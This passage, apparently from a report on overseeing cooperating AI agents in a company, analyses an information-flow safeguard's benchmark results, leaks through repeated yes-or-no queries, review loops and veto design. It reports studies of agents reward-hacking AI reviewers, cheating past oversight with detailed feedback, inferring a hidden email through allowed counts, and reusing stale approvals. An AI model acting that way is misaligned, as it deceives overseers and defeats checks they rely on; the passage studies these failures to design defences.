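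Distributed Sentinel helped least with the most careful model, Claude Opus 4.6. It stopped 148 of GPT-5.4-mini's 156 violations, or 95 percent, but only 13 of Opus's 22. If it had caught 95 percent of Opus's violations too, the remaining violation rate would have been 0.7 percent instead of 5.6 percent. The cases Opus got wrong were apparently also hard for Distributed Sentinel to catch. When systems tend to fail on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and a company cannot estimate the combined risk by multiplying their failure rates.

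The rates for individual models are given to a decimal place, but they are less certain than they appear because they do not match the paper's breakdown by category. For Claude Opus 4.6, the breakdown lists zero violations in six of the nine categories and at most 15 percent in any of them. The overall rate could be 13.8 percent only if at least three quarters of the cases belonged to one category.

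*CI-Work* (2026) provides independent support for the broader finding that models handle confidential information unreliably at work. In this benchmark of office tasks, agents had access to both necessary and sensitive information, and violation rates ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87 percent for Grok-3. Those agents could read the sensitive material, so their failures were errors of judgement. An agent facing a context-fragmented violation also lacks the decisive fact.

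### Blocked legitimate cases

The designers also compared Distributed Sentinel with two simpler checks, one that uses GPT-5.4 to judge each action on its own and one that searches for keywords. They summarise the results with the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of blocks that stop a real violation and recall is the share of violations that the system blocks.

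For Distributed Sentinel, they report a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.96 and an accuracy, or share of correct decisions, of 0.92. They do not state how many of the 40 legitimate cases it blocked, but the number follows from these figures:

- A recall of 0.96 means that the system blocked about 154 of the 160 violations.
- A precision of 0.93 then implies about 166 blocks in total, of which about 12 hit legitimate cases.
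- An accuracy of 0.92 implies about 184 correct decisions. Subtracting the 154 blocked violations leaves about 30 legitimate cases that went through and 10 that did not.

The two estimates differ because of rounding, and 11 is the only whole number that fits all the reported figures. Distributed Sentinel therefore blocked 11 of the 40 legitimate cases, or 27.5 percent. The same arithmetic gives the counts for the simpler checks. The last row, which the designers did not include, gives the score for a program that blocks everything.

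| Method | Violations blocked (of 160) | Legitimate cases blocked (of 40) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 154 | 11 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 judging single actions | 118 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Keyword rules | 77 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Blocking everything | 160 | 40 | 0.89 |

A program that blocks everything has a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 because four fifths of the benchmark is violations, so wrongful blocks have little effect on the score. In a company where violations are rare, a much smaller share of blocks would be correct.

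The 27.5 percent is far above the estimate in the designers' user study, where 24 security engineers, software developers and compliance officers from six companies estimated that the system would block less than 2 percent of legitimate operations. But each participant had reviewed 50 decisions, of which 30 were correct blocks, 10 were correct approvals and 10 were ambiguous. The sample included no clearly wrongful blocks, so participants had little basis for an estimate. The finding that 92 percent would recommend the system has the same weakness.

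A further test suggests that wrongful blocks can be even more common. The system worked from text that an agent had written, and five different models were each tested at matching the text to records. The reported precision and recall imply that the system blocked between 13 and about 20 of the 40 legitimate cases, depending on the model. It blocked the most with a small model that the designers had trained for the job. That model tended to match a text to too many records, which also made it the best at preventing violations, with only 2.9 percent getting through.

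The designers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.53 without provenance labels, to 0.62 without the queries between departments, to 0.79 without the matching of text to records, to 0.83 without the information about which conversation a text came from, and to 0.86 without the simulation. Most of the benefit thus comes from moving restrictions between departments, though these scores are subject to the benchmark's weaknesses.

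### Overlap between the rules and the test cases

A detection system can score well on a benchmark because its designers knew what the benchmark would contain. The sample code for Distributed Sentinel gives some reason for concern about this. Its first rule looks for side-channel attacks, which are also one of the benchmark's nine categories. Other rules look for salary data leaving the company together with personal data, or for a cumulative risk score of at least 0.7. The code reads each item's sensitivity and category directly from the benchmark's record of the case.

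In the side-channel cases, an agent combines harmless facts to infer a sensitive one. These cases use an action called "correlate", so a rule could recognise them by that word alone. GPT-5.4 and the keyword filter caught none of them, while Distributed Sentinel caught 95 percent. Overall, Distributed Sentinel blocked 36 more violations than GPT-5.4, and 19 of those 36 were side-channel cases if the category has 20 cases, as its percentages suggest.

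The designers also wrote a central rule checker with access to the sensitivity of all data and to a table of which departments may share what. It agreed with the benchmark's labels in 197 of the 200 cases. The designers take this as support for the labels, but they wrote both the scenarios and the checker's nine rules, so the agreement mainly shows that the rules fit the scenarios. The checker's result also raises the question of how much accuracy a company loses by keeping its records in separate departments. The designers planned a comparison with a central version of Sentinel that sees part of every department's records, but their results table does not include it.

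*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a companion study of single agents, has better labels. It tested five models on 120 office tasks, such as sharing a folder that happens to contain a restricted file. Human reviewers read all 600 records of what the agents did and changed 5.3 percent of the original labels. The single-agent Sentinel, with access to all the relevant facts, reached 93.0 percent accuracy, versus 68.8 percent for a filter that could read only visible content. In 599 usable records, Sentinel missed 37 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of 295 sound actions, or 1.7 percent. That rate is close to what the user-study participants expected, but this version of Sentinel kept all its facts in one place.

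In the same study, when Wu and Gong randomly deleted half of the people, documents and other entries that the checks relied on, recall fell from 100 percent to about 52 percent. Deleting a single frequent outside contact lowered recall by 23 points. Telling the agents the company's general rules reduced violations from 95.3 to 40.7 percent of the risky cases, although the agents still did not know which files or people the rules applied to. For the retailer, the deletion results suggest starting with its most important suppliers and keeping those entries up to date.

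### Information flow control

Provenance labels are based on information flow control, which restricts where a file's contents may go after someone has opened it. Ordinary access control only decides who may open the file. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns each piece of information to a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which others. When a program computes something from information in classes *A* and *B*, the result belongs to the combined class *A* ⊕ *B*. It may move to class *C* only if the rules permit a flow from *A* ⊕ *B* to *C*. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

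Companies with several departments also need to decide who can lift a restriction. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) designed labels for systems without an authority that everyone trusts. Users can share data with a program they distrust, control how it passes the data on, and relax the restrictions on their own data. In the retailer's case, legal could release its information about the supplier when the inquiry ends, without asking a central administrator. But Myers and Liskov later acknowledged in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* that flow control "has been difficult to put into practice".

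The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces several current defences for agents to this work. Language models make the approach harder because they process everything in their context as one stream, and nobody can tell exactly which source influenced a sentence. The safe choice is to give each output the labels of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label and the labels become useless. If purchasing's agent read one restricted note from legal, every later email it sent to any supplier would carry legal's restriction.

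Distributed Sentinel avoids this by labelling a text only with the entries it appears to mention. This makes the system usable, but it depends on correct matching, and paraphrases are still difficult. In a test with 20 phrases, GPT-5 mini identified both the data and its destination for all 5 exact names but for only 5 of 8 paraphrases. For example, it interpreted "comp data" as salary data when the phrase referred to pay bands.

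Information can also spread without any text to match. Denning describes a program that sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. Somebody who knows that *b* was not zero at the start can look at *b* afterwards and tell whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. Likewise, a supplier that is usually paid in advance can suspect a problem when the retailer offers payment on delivery, even if purchasing's email does not mention an inquiry.

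### Violations outside the guarantee

The Distributed Sentinel paper proves that any action the system allows breaks none of the company's rules, under three assumptions: the company has written down all its constraints, labels reach every system that needs them, and each violation breaks a constraint that some department has in its own records.

Some secrets can be worked out by combining facts that departments would each agree to share. Suppose the retailer plans to close a site and has not told the staff. Human resources has stopped hiring there, the warehouse is moving its stock and purchasing has cancelled the cleaning contract from June. Each department may be willing to share its own fact with an outside recruiter, so each would answer yes to a query. But anyone with all three facts can work out that the site is closing. The system checks each label separately, and no department has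 a rule about the combination.

The original theory has the same gap. In Denning's model, pieces of information may flow to a recipient together if and only if each may flow there separately. To block the combination, the retailer would have to mark at least one of the three facts as confidential, although it is harmless alone. Distributed Sentinel caught 95 percent of the benchmark's aggregation cases, and its sample code has rules for particular dangerous combinations. But someone has to foresee each combination, and the software needs a record of what several departments have shared.

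*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this type of leak in scenarios where no single agent knows enough to infer a secret, but someone who questions several agents can piece it together. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that when agents pass their work along a chain, limiting how much each agent's output reveals about its own confidential data does not limit the whole chain's leakage to the same degree.

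Distributed Sentinel could also fail to consult legal about the retailer's 144,000-euro prepayment, because it sends a query only for labels that an agent has received. If legal has never sent purchasing anything about the supplier, purchasing has no label from legal to trigger a query. Although the design prevents restricted information from spreading too far, it doesn't ensure that relevant information reaches the departments that need it. The retailer would need a separate rule that sends every large prepayment to legal for a check.

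### What repeated yes-or-no answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret, although it contains at most one bit of information and the designers present this limit as a strong protection of privacy. If purchasing asks legal about prepaying 50 suppliers and legal refuses only one, purchasing can guess that this supplier has a legal problem.

Repeated questions can also uncover a number. Suppose the company has between 0 and 256,000 euros to spare, and finance says whether it can afford a given prepayment but keeps the exact amount of spare cash secret. Purchasing could ask about 128,000 euros, then about 64,000 or 192,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After eight questions it would know the amount to within 1,000 euros, because eight halvings divide the range by 2⁸ = 256.

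In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) report that an agent used a similar method. Their software hid an email address from the agent but let it filter records by that address and count the matches. The agent found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". Each request was allowed, but the counts revealed parts of the hidden address.

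Distributed Sentinel acknowledges that a malicious sidecar could learn more through repeated queries. It leaves countermeasures, such as limiting the number of queries or adding random noise to the answers, to future work. It does offer zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let a department show that it computed an answer correctly without revealing its records. The paper recommends them for cases in which even a yes or no would reveal too much, but they still reveal the yes or no.

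The label can reveal information before any query. In the Titan example, it gives marketing's sidecar the tag "NDA" and the ban on external audiences, so the one-bit limit applies only to the later answer. The company could send just an identifier, but then refusals would be harder to understand. Participants in the user study rated the reasons for blocks 4.3 out of 5 for clarity, and those reasons named the item, the department and the constraint. The marketing agent does not receive these details. For the retailer, a useful compromise would be to tell purchasing which payment terms are acceptable without explaining why.

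### Other designs from 2026

Millstone and colleagues place their checks between an agent and its tools. The owner of a data source sets limits on what any agent may see or do, and the people who build an agent can only tighten them. For example, legal could let purchasing's agent read which payment terms a supplier qualifies for, but remove the case notes before the record reaches the agent. In tests with four models, the share of runs that exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action fell from 57.6 percent with written rules alone to 0.2 percent with the checks. The share of fulfilled tasks also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent.

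Part of that decline was intended, because some tasks asked for things the policy should stop. The tests included only five tasks that the software was supposed to leave unchanged, too few to estimate how often it would obstruct normal work. The researchers work for Redpanda, a data company whose production system is the basis for the prototype. They note that their software does not secure messages between agents. It can stop purchasing's agent from opening legal's notes, but it cannot stop legal's agent from mentioning them in a message.

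Messages between agents are a common weak point. According to *AgentLeak* (2026), agents that delegate a task often pass on its full context, including sensitive details that a filter would remove from anything sent to a user. The agent frameworks it examined had no comparable protection for these internal messages.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which gives up some separation between departments to detect paraphrases better. The company registers each sensitive record and its permitted recipients, and code tracks which records an agent may have used. Before a message leaves, a checker compares it with the full text of those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Because the checker can read the original, it is more likely than a keyword filter to recognise a reworded secret. But it needs access to the confidential records of every department it protects,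 which makes it an attractive target.

Labels also work only where software can track the information. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested whether a label survives when one agent passes an untrusted instruction to another. The label survived when the message went through the controlled channel, and the software blocked the second agent's action. The protection does not cover an agent that paraphrases the instruction over another channel. Distributed Sentinel has the same limitation, because an agent that can write to a shared document without going through its sidecar can share information without the label.

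*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs where the information in an agent's actions came from after the agent has acted. It scored an F1 of 0.928 on 400 scenarios, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that uses flow control. Like Distributed Sentinel, NeuroTaint was tested on a benchmark built by its own designers. Such an audit can help a company find channels that its labels do not cover, but it comes too late to stop an email that has already been sent.

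Sometimes a department can avoid sharing the data. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which agents work with placeholders, and a trusted program inserts the real values when a message leaves the company. Purchasing's agent could prepare a payment form without holding the supplier's bank account number. This works for values that the agent only has to pass on, but not for the open inquiry, because purchasing has to choose different payment terms in response to it.

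## How one system's feedback changes another's work

To replace the prepayment with terms that legal will accept, purchasing needs a refusal that specifies what to change. The two systems then enter a revision loop in which purchasing proposes the order, legal criticises it, and purchasing revises it for legal to review again. The loop ends when legal accepts the order or the company's rules allow no further attempts.

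Research systems often decide acceptance with a score. In *RAVEL* (2026), a framework for testing writing agents, a reviewer gives each draft a score *r* between 1 and 10 and a written critique. For a threshold *τ*,

the draft is complete if *r* ≥ *τ* and needs revision if *r* < *τ*.

A loop with only this rule may never end. The writing system *R2-Write* (2026) stops after three rounds because most drafts reach the required quality within two or three, and further rounds risk over-revision. A writing system can release an imperfect draft at that point, but a retailer should not pay 144,000 euros for an order that legal has refused three times. An order still refused after the last round has to stay blocked or go to a person.

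### What useful feedback contains

Useful feedback names the rule or fact at issue, gives the evidence and states the smallest change that would satisfy the reviewer. Finance can usually provide all three. For example, it might reply that the company can spare 96,000 euros on the payment date, attach the cash forecast and ask purchasing to cut the prepayment by 48,000 euros. Legal has a harder choice about what to share because its evidence is confidential.

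| Legal's reply | What purchasing can do next | What purchasing learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal: "Blocked" | Guess, for example by trying a smaller order or a later date | Legal objects to something |
| Reason code: "No prepayment to this supplier" | Offer payment on delivery | Legal has doubts about the supplier |
| Full explanation with the case notes | Choose new terms and reconsider other orders from the supplier | The inquiry and its details, which it could reveal in an email |

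A reason code comes from a fixed list that the company writes in advance. For this order, it is nearly as useful as the full explanation and discloses much less, but it works only for objections that someone foresaw. Even bare refusals can disclose information. If purchasing can retry as often as it likes, it can find legal's limit by halving the amount, just as it could uncover finance's spare cash.

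Even the smallest acceptable change can reveal a secret. Under the earlier assumptions, the order breaks even at a prepayment of

36,000 × (1 − *p*) / *p* euros,

where *p* is the chance of non-delivery. Legal's estimate of 25 percent gives 108,000 euros. If legal replies "at most 108,000 euros", purchasing can solve the same formula for *p* and recover the 25 percent, far above the 2 percent it assumes for an ordinary supplier. "Payment on delivery" hides the estimate, but it also rules out smaller prepayments that would have been worth the risk.

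### Artificial Organisations

Waites recorded hundreds of revision loops in a system that writes documents from sources supplied by a user. Three of its seven agents do the main work. The Composer writes a draft. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and, if it finds an unsupported claim, sends the draft back with an explanation. Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which sees the assignment and the draft but not the sources, and gives a score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 85, the draft returns to the Composer with the criticism from all earlier rounds.

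The system completed 327 of 474 tasks, or 69 percent, in early 2026. Another 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. The Corroborator reviewed 733 drafts and classed 381, or 52 percent, as fabricated. In the 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts. The average relative rise was 79 percent, and tasks took 4.3 rounds on average. A completed task cost about 29 cents.

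The 52 percent measures how often the Corroborator objected, which may differ from how often the Composer invented something. The Corroborator rejects a draft for a single unsupported claim, even if the claim is true. It rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features because the documentation did not cover those features, although some of them existed. A reviewer that tossed a coin would also produce the nearly even split between rejections and approvals, which Waites takes as a sign that the Corroborator can tell good drafts from bad. The rates of missed errors and wrongful rejections are unknown because there is no comparison against human fact-checkers.

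The stopping rule probably accounts for part of the 79 percent. If the Critic's scores for an unchanged draft varied evenly between 40 and 100, the first score would average 70. A quarter of reviews would reach 85, so acceptance would take four reviews on average, and the accepted score would average 92.5, a gain of 22.5 points without any edits. Real scores probably vary less, so the feedback may still explain most of the gain. Waites could check this by having new reviewers score first and last drafts without knowing which is which.

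Revision can bring real gains when the score comes from an external source. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours revising programs for optimisation problems. After each attempt they received a test result, which persuasive wording cannot improve. Average performance rose by more than 400 points across all the models.

The evidence is weaker for written work. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), human judges reliably noticed when refinement improved a text's quality, but they could not tell texts of comparable quality apart. In 12 runs of *HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, the average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 4.8 to 5.9 and then 6.3 out of 10. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The retailer's loop may have a similar limit, since revision can improve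 the terms of an order but cannot make the supplier more reliable.

### From fabrication to refusal

One of Waites's tasks was impossible. The Composer had to summarise the themes and ideas of a literature review, but its only source was a list of search results with titles, authors and short snippets.

| Round | What the Composer produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes | Corroborator: fabricated |
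| 2 | A note that the source did not fit the task, with a request for clarification | Corroborator: fabricated |
| 3 | A plain bibliography | Critic: 28 |
| 4 | A refusal with four alternatives | Critic: 85 |
| 5 | A fuller account of the refusal, with ways to prevent the problem | Critic: 92 |

Waites argues that the structure produced this honesty, since nobody had told the agents to refuse. But the Composer's instructions forbid fabrication, and all the agents have instructions to acknowledge uncertainty. The Composer also had access to theories of institutional design during this task, which may have shaped its answer. Waites acknowledges the second problem and mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without such material.

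In the second round, the Composer was honest about the problem but received the same verdict as for inventing themes, because it had produced nothing to verify. A loop that can only accept or reject proposals pressures the proposer to produce something. The retailer should therefore let purchasing return "no acceptable terms found" as a valid result.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that separate reviewers outperform one agent that checks its own work. Every agent ran on a Claude 4.5 model, and the system itself supplied the verdicts and scores. Under Waites's direction, it also analysed its own logs and wrote the paper. He acknowledges these limits and proposes comparing the system with a single agent and with agents that are merely told not to read the sources.

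### Withholding information from a reviewer

Waites hides the sources from the Critic so that it judges what a reader would see. A reviewer who knows that evidence exists may accept a claim the text does not support well. Journals use the same idea when they hide authors' names from reviewers. The software enforces the separation by giving the Critic no tool for opening the sources.

Withholding information can also stop two reviewers from making the same mistake. Suppose that a misleading note from purchasing accompanies one in ten harmful orders and convinces every reviewer that reads it. On the other orders, each reviewer misses 10 percent, independently of the other. If both reviewers see the notes, the share of harmful orders that gets past both is

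0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109, or 10.9 percent.

If only the first reviewer sees them, the share falls to

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.019, or 1.9 percent.

The benefit depends on what information the company withholds from each reviewer. The finance system does not need purchasing's favorable opinion of the supplier or legal's decision, but it must see the amount and payment date. Hiding facts that a reviewer needs would recreate the context-fragmented violations described earlier. Two reviewers that run on the same model may also miss the same problems, even if they read different documents.

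Waites did not test a version in which the Critic could see the sources, so his claim that hiding them helps is untested. The separation is also incomplete, because the Critic receives only drafts that the Corroborator has passed and could infer that the sources support them. One part of the paper also gives the Critic a tool for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, but the appendix limits the Critic to the draft and the assignment.

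### When the proposer learns to satisfy the reviewer

A proposer can raise its chance of approval without fixing the fault. Suppose legal checks only prepayments above 100,000 euros. Purchasing might split the 144,000-euro prepayment into two payments of 72,000 and find that the order goes through, even though the supplier would still hold the same amount of the company's money. Purchasing need not intend to deceive anyone, because a process that keeps any version that passes will keep this one too.

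Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that finds defects and explains its findings. After an automatic optimiser rewrote the system's instructions, the share of explanations that an AI judge approved rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new explanations used wording that the judge tended to approve, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. The original account, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), adds that a judge agreed with human labels in 80 percent of cases on the small sample used to tune it, but in only 51.9 percent on the full set.

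That case was not an experiment, but *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested a similar effect by repeatedly rewriting the rhetoric of research papers. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, AI reviewers' scores under the standard setting rose by an average of 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, then rose little further. With GPT-5.5, they rose only 0.08 points after three rounds. The effect therefore depends heavily on which models write and review.

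Detailed feedback may help a proposer evade review. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to cheat on research tasks and get past three AI reviewers, which saw only the submitted code and the reported score. The agents had up to five attempts, and after a rejection they received either a generic refusal or detailed feedback, which included the decision, the reviewers' reasons and a record of earlier attempts. Across 79 model-task pairs, a cheat got through in 16 with generic refusals and 32 with detailed feedback.

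The detailed version included the history of attempts as well as the reasons, so Huang and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the reasons. A purchasing system would also not normally be told to evade the legal department. But even without such instructions, agents in the same study exploited the evaluation in 30.5 percent of sessions on open-ended research tasks and 2.9 percent on narrower programming tasks. The experiment did not measure how much the detailed reasons would help an agent trying to comply, so it does not show whether the extra evasions outweigh the better revisions.

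An agent can also learn this behaviour through training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained only to score well with an automatic scorer kept earning higher scores but did progressively worse on separate tests of counselling and creative writing. A retailer that trained its purchasing system on the orders legal had accepted could face the same problem, even if each revision loop were short.

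A reviewer that adds the same amount to every score is less harmful because, as Wahi points out, it still ranks proposals correctly. Revising for a higher score is then still revising for quality, but with a fixed threshold, revision stops too early. This bias can be large. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the average scores of the strictest and most lenient AI reviewers differed by 2.8 points across 117 papers. A company should therefore set a separate threshold for each reviewer.

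Huang and colleagues recommend using measurements that the proposer cannot control and independently recalculating its results. In the retailer's case, finance's ledger could add up everything the company would pay the supplier before delivery. Splitting the prepayment would not change that total.

### When the reviewer gives way

A reviewer may also drop a sound objection after repeated attempts to overturn it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose the better of two answers in 100 pairs. When they repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When they argued for the opposite verdict, 49 percent changed. In a balanced test, where they argued for one answer regardless of the original verdict, 19.4 percent changed.

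In the first of these tests, which used human preferences to judge correctness, the models reversed 54 percent of wrong verdicts and 45 percent of correct ones. But 68 percent of the verdicts were correct to begin with, so about 64 percent of the reversals replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. These rates imply that agreement with people fell from 68 to about 55 percent. Pressure can therefore make a good reviewer less accurate even if it reverses a larger share of wrong verdicts than of correct ones.

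Newer models have the same weakness. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine models on tasks such as detecting harmful or machine-written text. When the same mild challenge was repeated, the models kept about 80 percent of their verdicts, and repetition had little further effect after the second turn. When another model adapted its arguments to their replies, they kept only about half after ten turns. Seventy percent of the changes made in response to these adapted arguments were away from the correct answer.

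The Meta researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the simpler challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but adaptive arguments worked about as often as they had on the borderline cases. The study has no human comparison, so people may change their verdicts at similar rates when challenged.

Both experiments kept the judged material fixed. In a revision loop, the proposal changes, so a new verdict may be right. *LLM-REVal* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell. After papers were revised in response to AI reviews, AI reviewers raised their average scores by 0.36 points for human-written papers and 0.30 for AI-written ones. After five cycles, they still rejected only 5 percent of the human-written papers. The papers may have improved, the revisions may have suited the reviewers' preferences, or some reviews may have been more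 lenient.

Repeated attempts can get a faulty order approved even without persuasion. If a reviewer has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the fault in each new version, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The near-perfect consistency that Dutta and Moharir found suggests that resubmitting an identical order would rarely work, so the risk comes from resubmitting it with superficial changes. The company should count all versions of an order towards the same limit, including those that purchasing submits under a new number.

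The software should also keep each objection open until someone records the changed term or new fact that resolved it. Otherwise, the legal department's system could stop mentioning the prepayment without ever declaring it safe. *SPINE* (2026), a test of how models respond to sustained pressure, separately records whether a model adopts the wrong position and whether it drops its correction from the reply.

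### When a stored lesson spreads an error

AI systems can store lessons from one task for use in later ones. If the legal department's system blocks a prepayment to a new supplier because that supplier is under inquiry, the purchasing system might record a broader rule, "legal rejects prepayments to new suppliers". Other systems that read this note may then avoid sound orders for months. The legal department's system would never receive those orders, so it could not correct the rule.

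Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents should store the guidance they derive from past tasks in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. In both versions they compared, agents kept records of past tasks and could derive guidance from them. One version discarded the guidance after use, while the other stored it for later tasks. Discarding it led to a higher success rate, averaged over three runs, in all four comparisons.

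| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. If purchasing follows the rule about new suppliers for a month, its records will contain only established suppliers, and an agent that reads them may derive the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found associations between old and new lessons that fit the idea, but did not show that the old lessons caused the new ones.

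Correct lessons can also become outdated. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents needed what they had learned in earlier tasks to complete a final one. They succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases when that experience was still valid. When it was out of date, their success rate was 46 percent after one earlier task and 26 percent after ten. Agents without experience succeeded in 3 to 10 percent of cases, so even outdated lessons were better than none on these tasks.

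Memory can help in other settings too. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), stored experience cut one model's reasoning errors from 22 to 14, although retrieving too many memories could reduce performance. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that agents could solve without memory but failed with it. An AI judge traced 52 percent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in only 20 percent of the failures. In the other failures traced to a stored item, the agent applied a valid item to the wrong case, misused it or overlooked a better one.

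The experiments by Wang and colleagues and in *Experience Rot* concern agents that learn from their own work, so they do not measure how quickly a mistaken lesson would spread between departments. The retailer can still limit the risk by storing legal's objection with the supplier's name, the date and a link to the decision, and by having purchasing ask legal again before applying the objection to another order.

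## When one unit's system may block another's action

Even with a revision loop, purchasing may disagree with legal and submit the order anyway. What happens then depends on which power the company has given legal. Besides advice and a veto, the company can choose from four other powers.

| Power | Effect on the retailer's order |
|---|---|
| Advice | Legal objects, and purchasing may go ahead |
| Vote | Legal has one vote in four, so the other units can outvote it |
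| Temporary hold | The order waits for a fixed time while legal checks the supplier |
| Veto | The order stays blocked until purchasing changes it or someone overrides legal |
| Emergency stop | The whole purchasing system halts, including its work on other orders |
| Later reversal | The order goes through, and the company then tries to cancel it and recover the money |

A vote works well when every unit has some evidence on the question. It works badly for the inquiry, because the other three systems have no information about it and therefore no reason to support legal's position. An emergency stop makes sense if purchasing's agent has sent forty strange orders in a minute and nobody knows why, but it is too drastic a response to one doubtful supplier.

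Several of these powers need what Chan and colleagues call an "oversight layer". It combines monitoring, which detects when a person or program should intervene, with an interface through which they can reject the action or supply missing information. Chan and colleagues compare it to a bank freezing an account or asking for further review. They treat rollbacks, which undo an action afterwards, as separate infrastructure. Rollbacks suit changes such as an update to staff pay, but they are little help once a failing supplier has spent the prepayment.

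### The terms of a veto

Purchasing and legal need the same written account of what legal may block. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a format with seven entries, ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩. Legal's veto might look like this:

| Entry | Legal's veto on prepayments |
|---|---|
| *a*, who is acting | The purchasing system |
| *x*, the kind of action | Paying a supplier before delivery |
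| *r*, what the rule protects | The company's bank account |
| *φ*, the condition | Legal has an open inquiry into the supplier |
| *δ*, the decision | Deny |
| *ε*, the evidence to keep | A signed record of the order's version, the reason and the time |
| *o*, who answers for the rule | The head of legal |

The seven entries do not include an expiry date or a person who may override the decision, so the retailer has to add both.

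A veto should cover totals as well as single actions. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a service desk where five agents could each compensate a customer within their own limits, while a company-wide cap applied to the customer's total. The agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and at least once with each of the ten models. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often. A finance veto on single payments would leave the same gap. Finance can close it by checking the ledger total, which also catches split prepayments.

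The grounds for blocking an action should be narrow enough that the legal department's system cannot block an order because of its price. Koch adds that an automatic check needs a clear rule and facts that software can read before the action. In his example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors" and "human approval above 5,000 euros" meet this standard. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair does not, because somebody has to judge what is fair. Koch offers this as a design method and has not tested it.

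The check also has to come at the right step. If legal reviews an order when purchasing first drafts it, the terms may change before payment. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found this fault in his own software for controlling agents that run commands on a computer. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could obtain approval, change the file and run it. A later version stopped only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse old approvals. Jing then tied each approval to the exact content and made it valid only once, which stopped all of these attempts. For the retailer, an approval that names one version of the order should also expire after one payment.

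A block should end when the reason for it no longer applies. Legal could set a review date for each block, so that a supplier does not stay barred for a year after the inquiry closes. Legal should keep the full reason in its own log, even if purchasing receives only a reason code, because whoever hears a dispute will need it. A named role outside purchasing should have the power to override a block.

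### The blocking threshold

To find the point at which a block pays, let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* the loss that a block avoids and *B* the benefit it forgoes. Blocking saves *H* with probability *p* and costs *B* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, or

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

For the retailer's order, *B* is 36,000 euros and *H* is 144,000, so the threshold is 36,000 / 180,000, or 20 percent, which matches the order's break-even point. At legal's estimate of 25 percent, blocking the order avoids an average loss of 9,000 euros.

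The threshold depends on the terms of the order as well as the supplier. If purchasing negotiates the prepayment down to 96,000 euros, the threshold rises to 27 percent, and legal, whose estimate is still 25 percent, should let the order through. The formula also gives every euro the same weight, so if losing the prepayment would leave the company unable to pay wages, *H* should include the cost of that too.

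Small errors in *p* matter little near the threshold. If the true probability were 22 percent, blocking would still gain 3,600 euros. Large errors are hard to discover because the company can't learn whether a supplier would have delivered on a blocked order, so Legal could be badly wrong about the suppliers it blocks and not find out.

The result changes when a unit counts only its own gains and losses. In this illustration, legal gets credit for 5 percent of the profit but blame for the whole loss, while purchasing gets credit for the whole profit but blame for only 10 percent of the loss.

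| Whose gains and losses count | *B* (euros) | *H* (euros) | Block when *p* exceeds |
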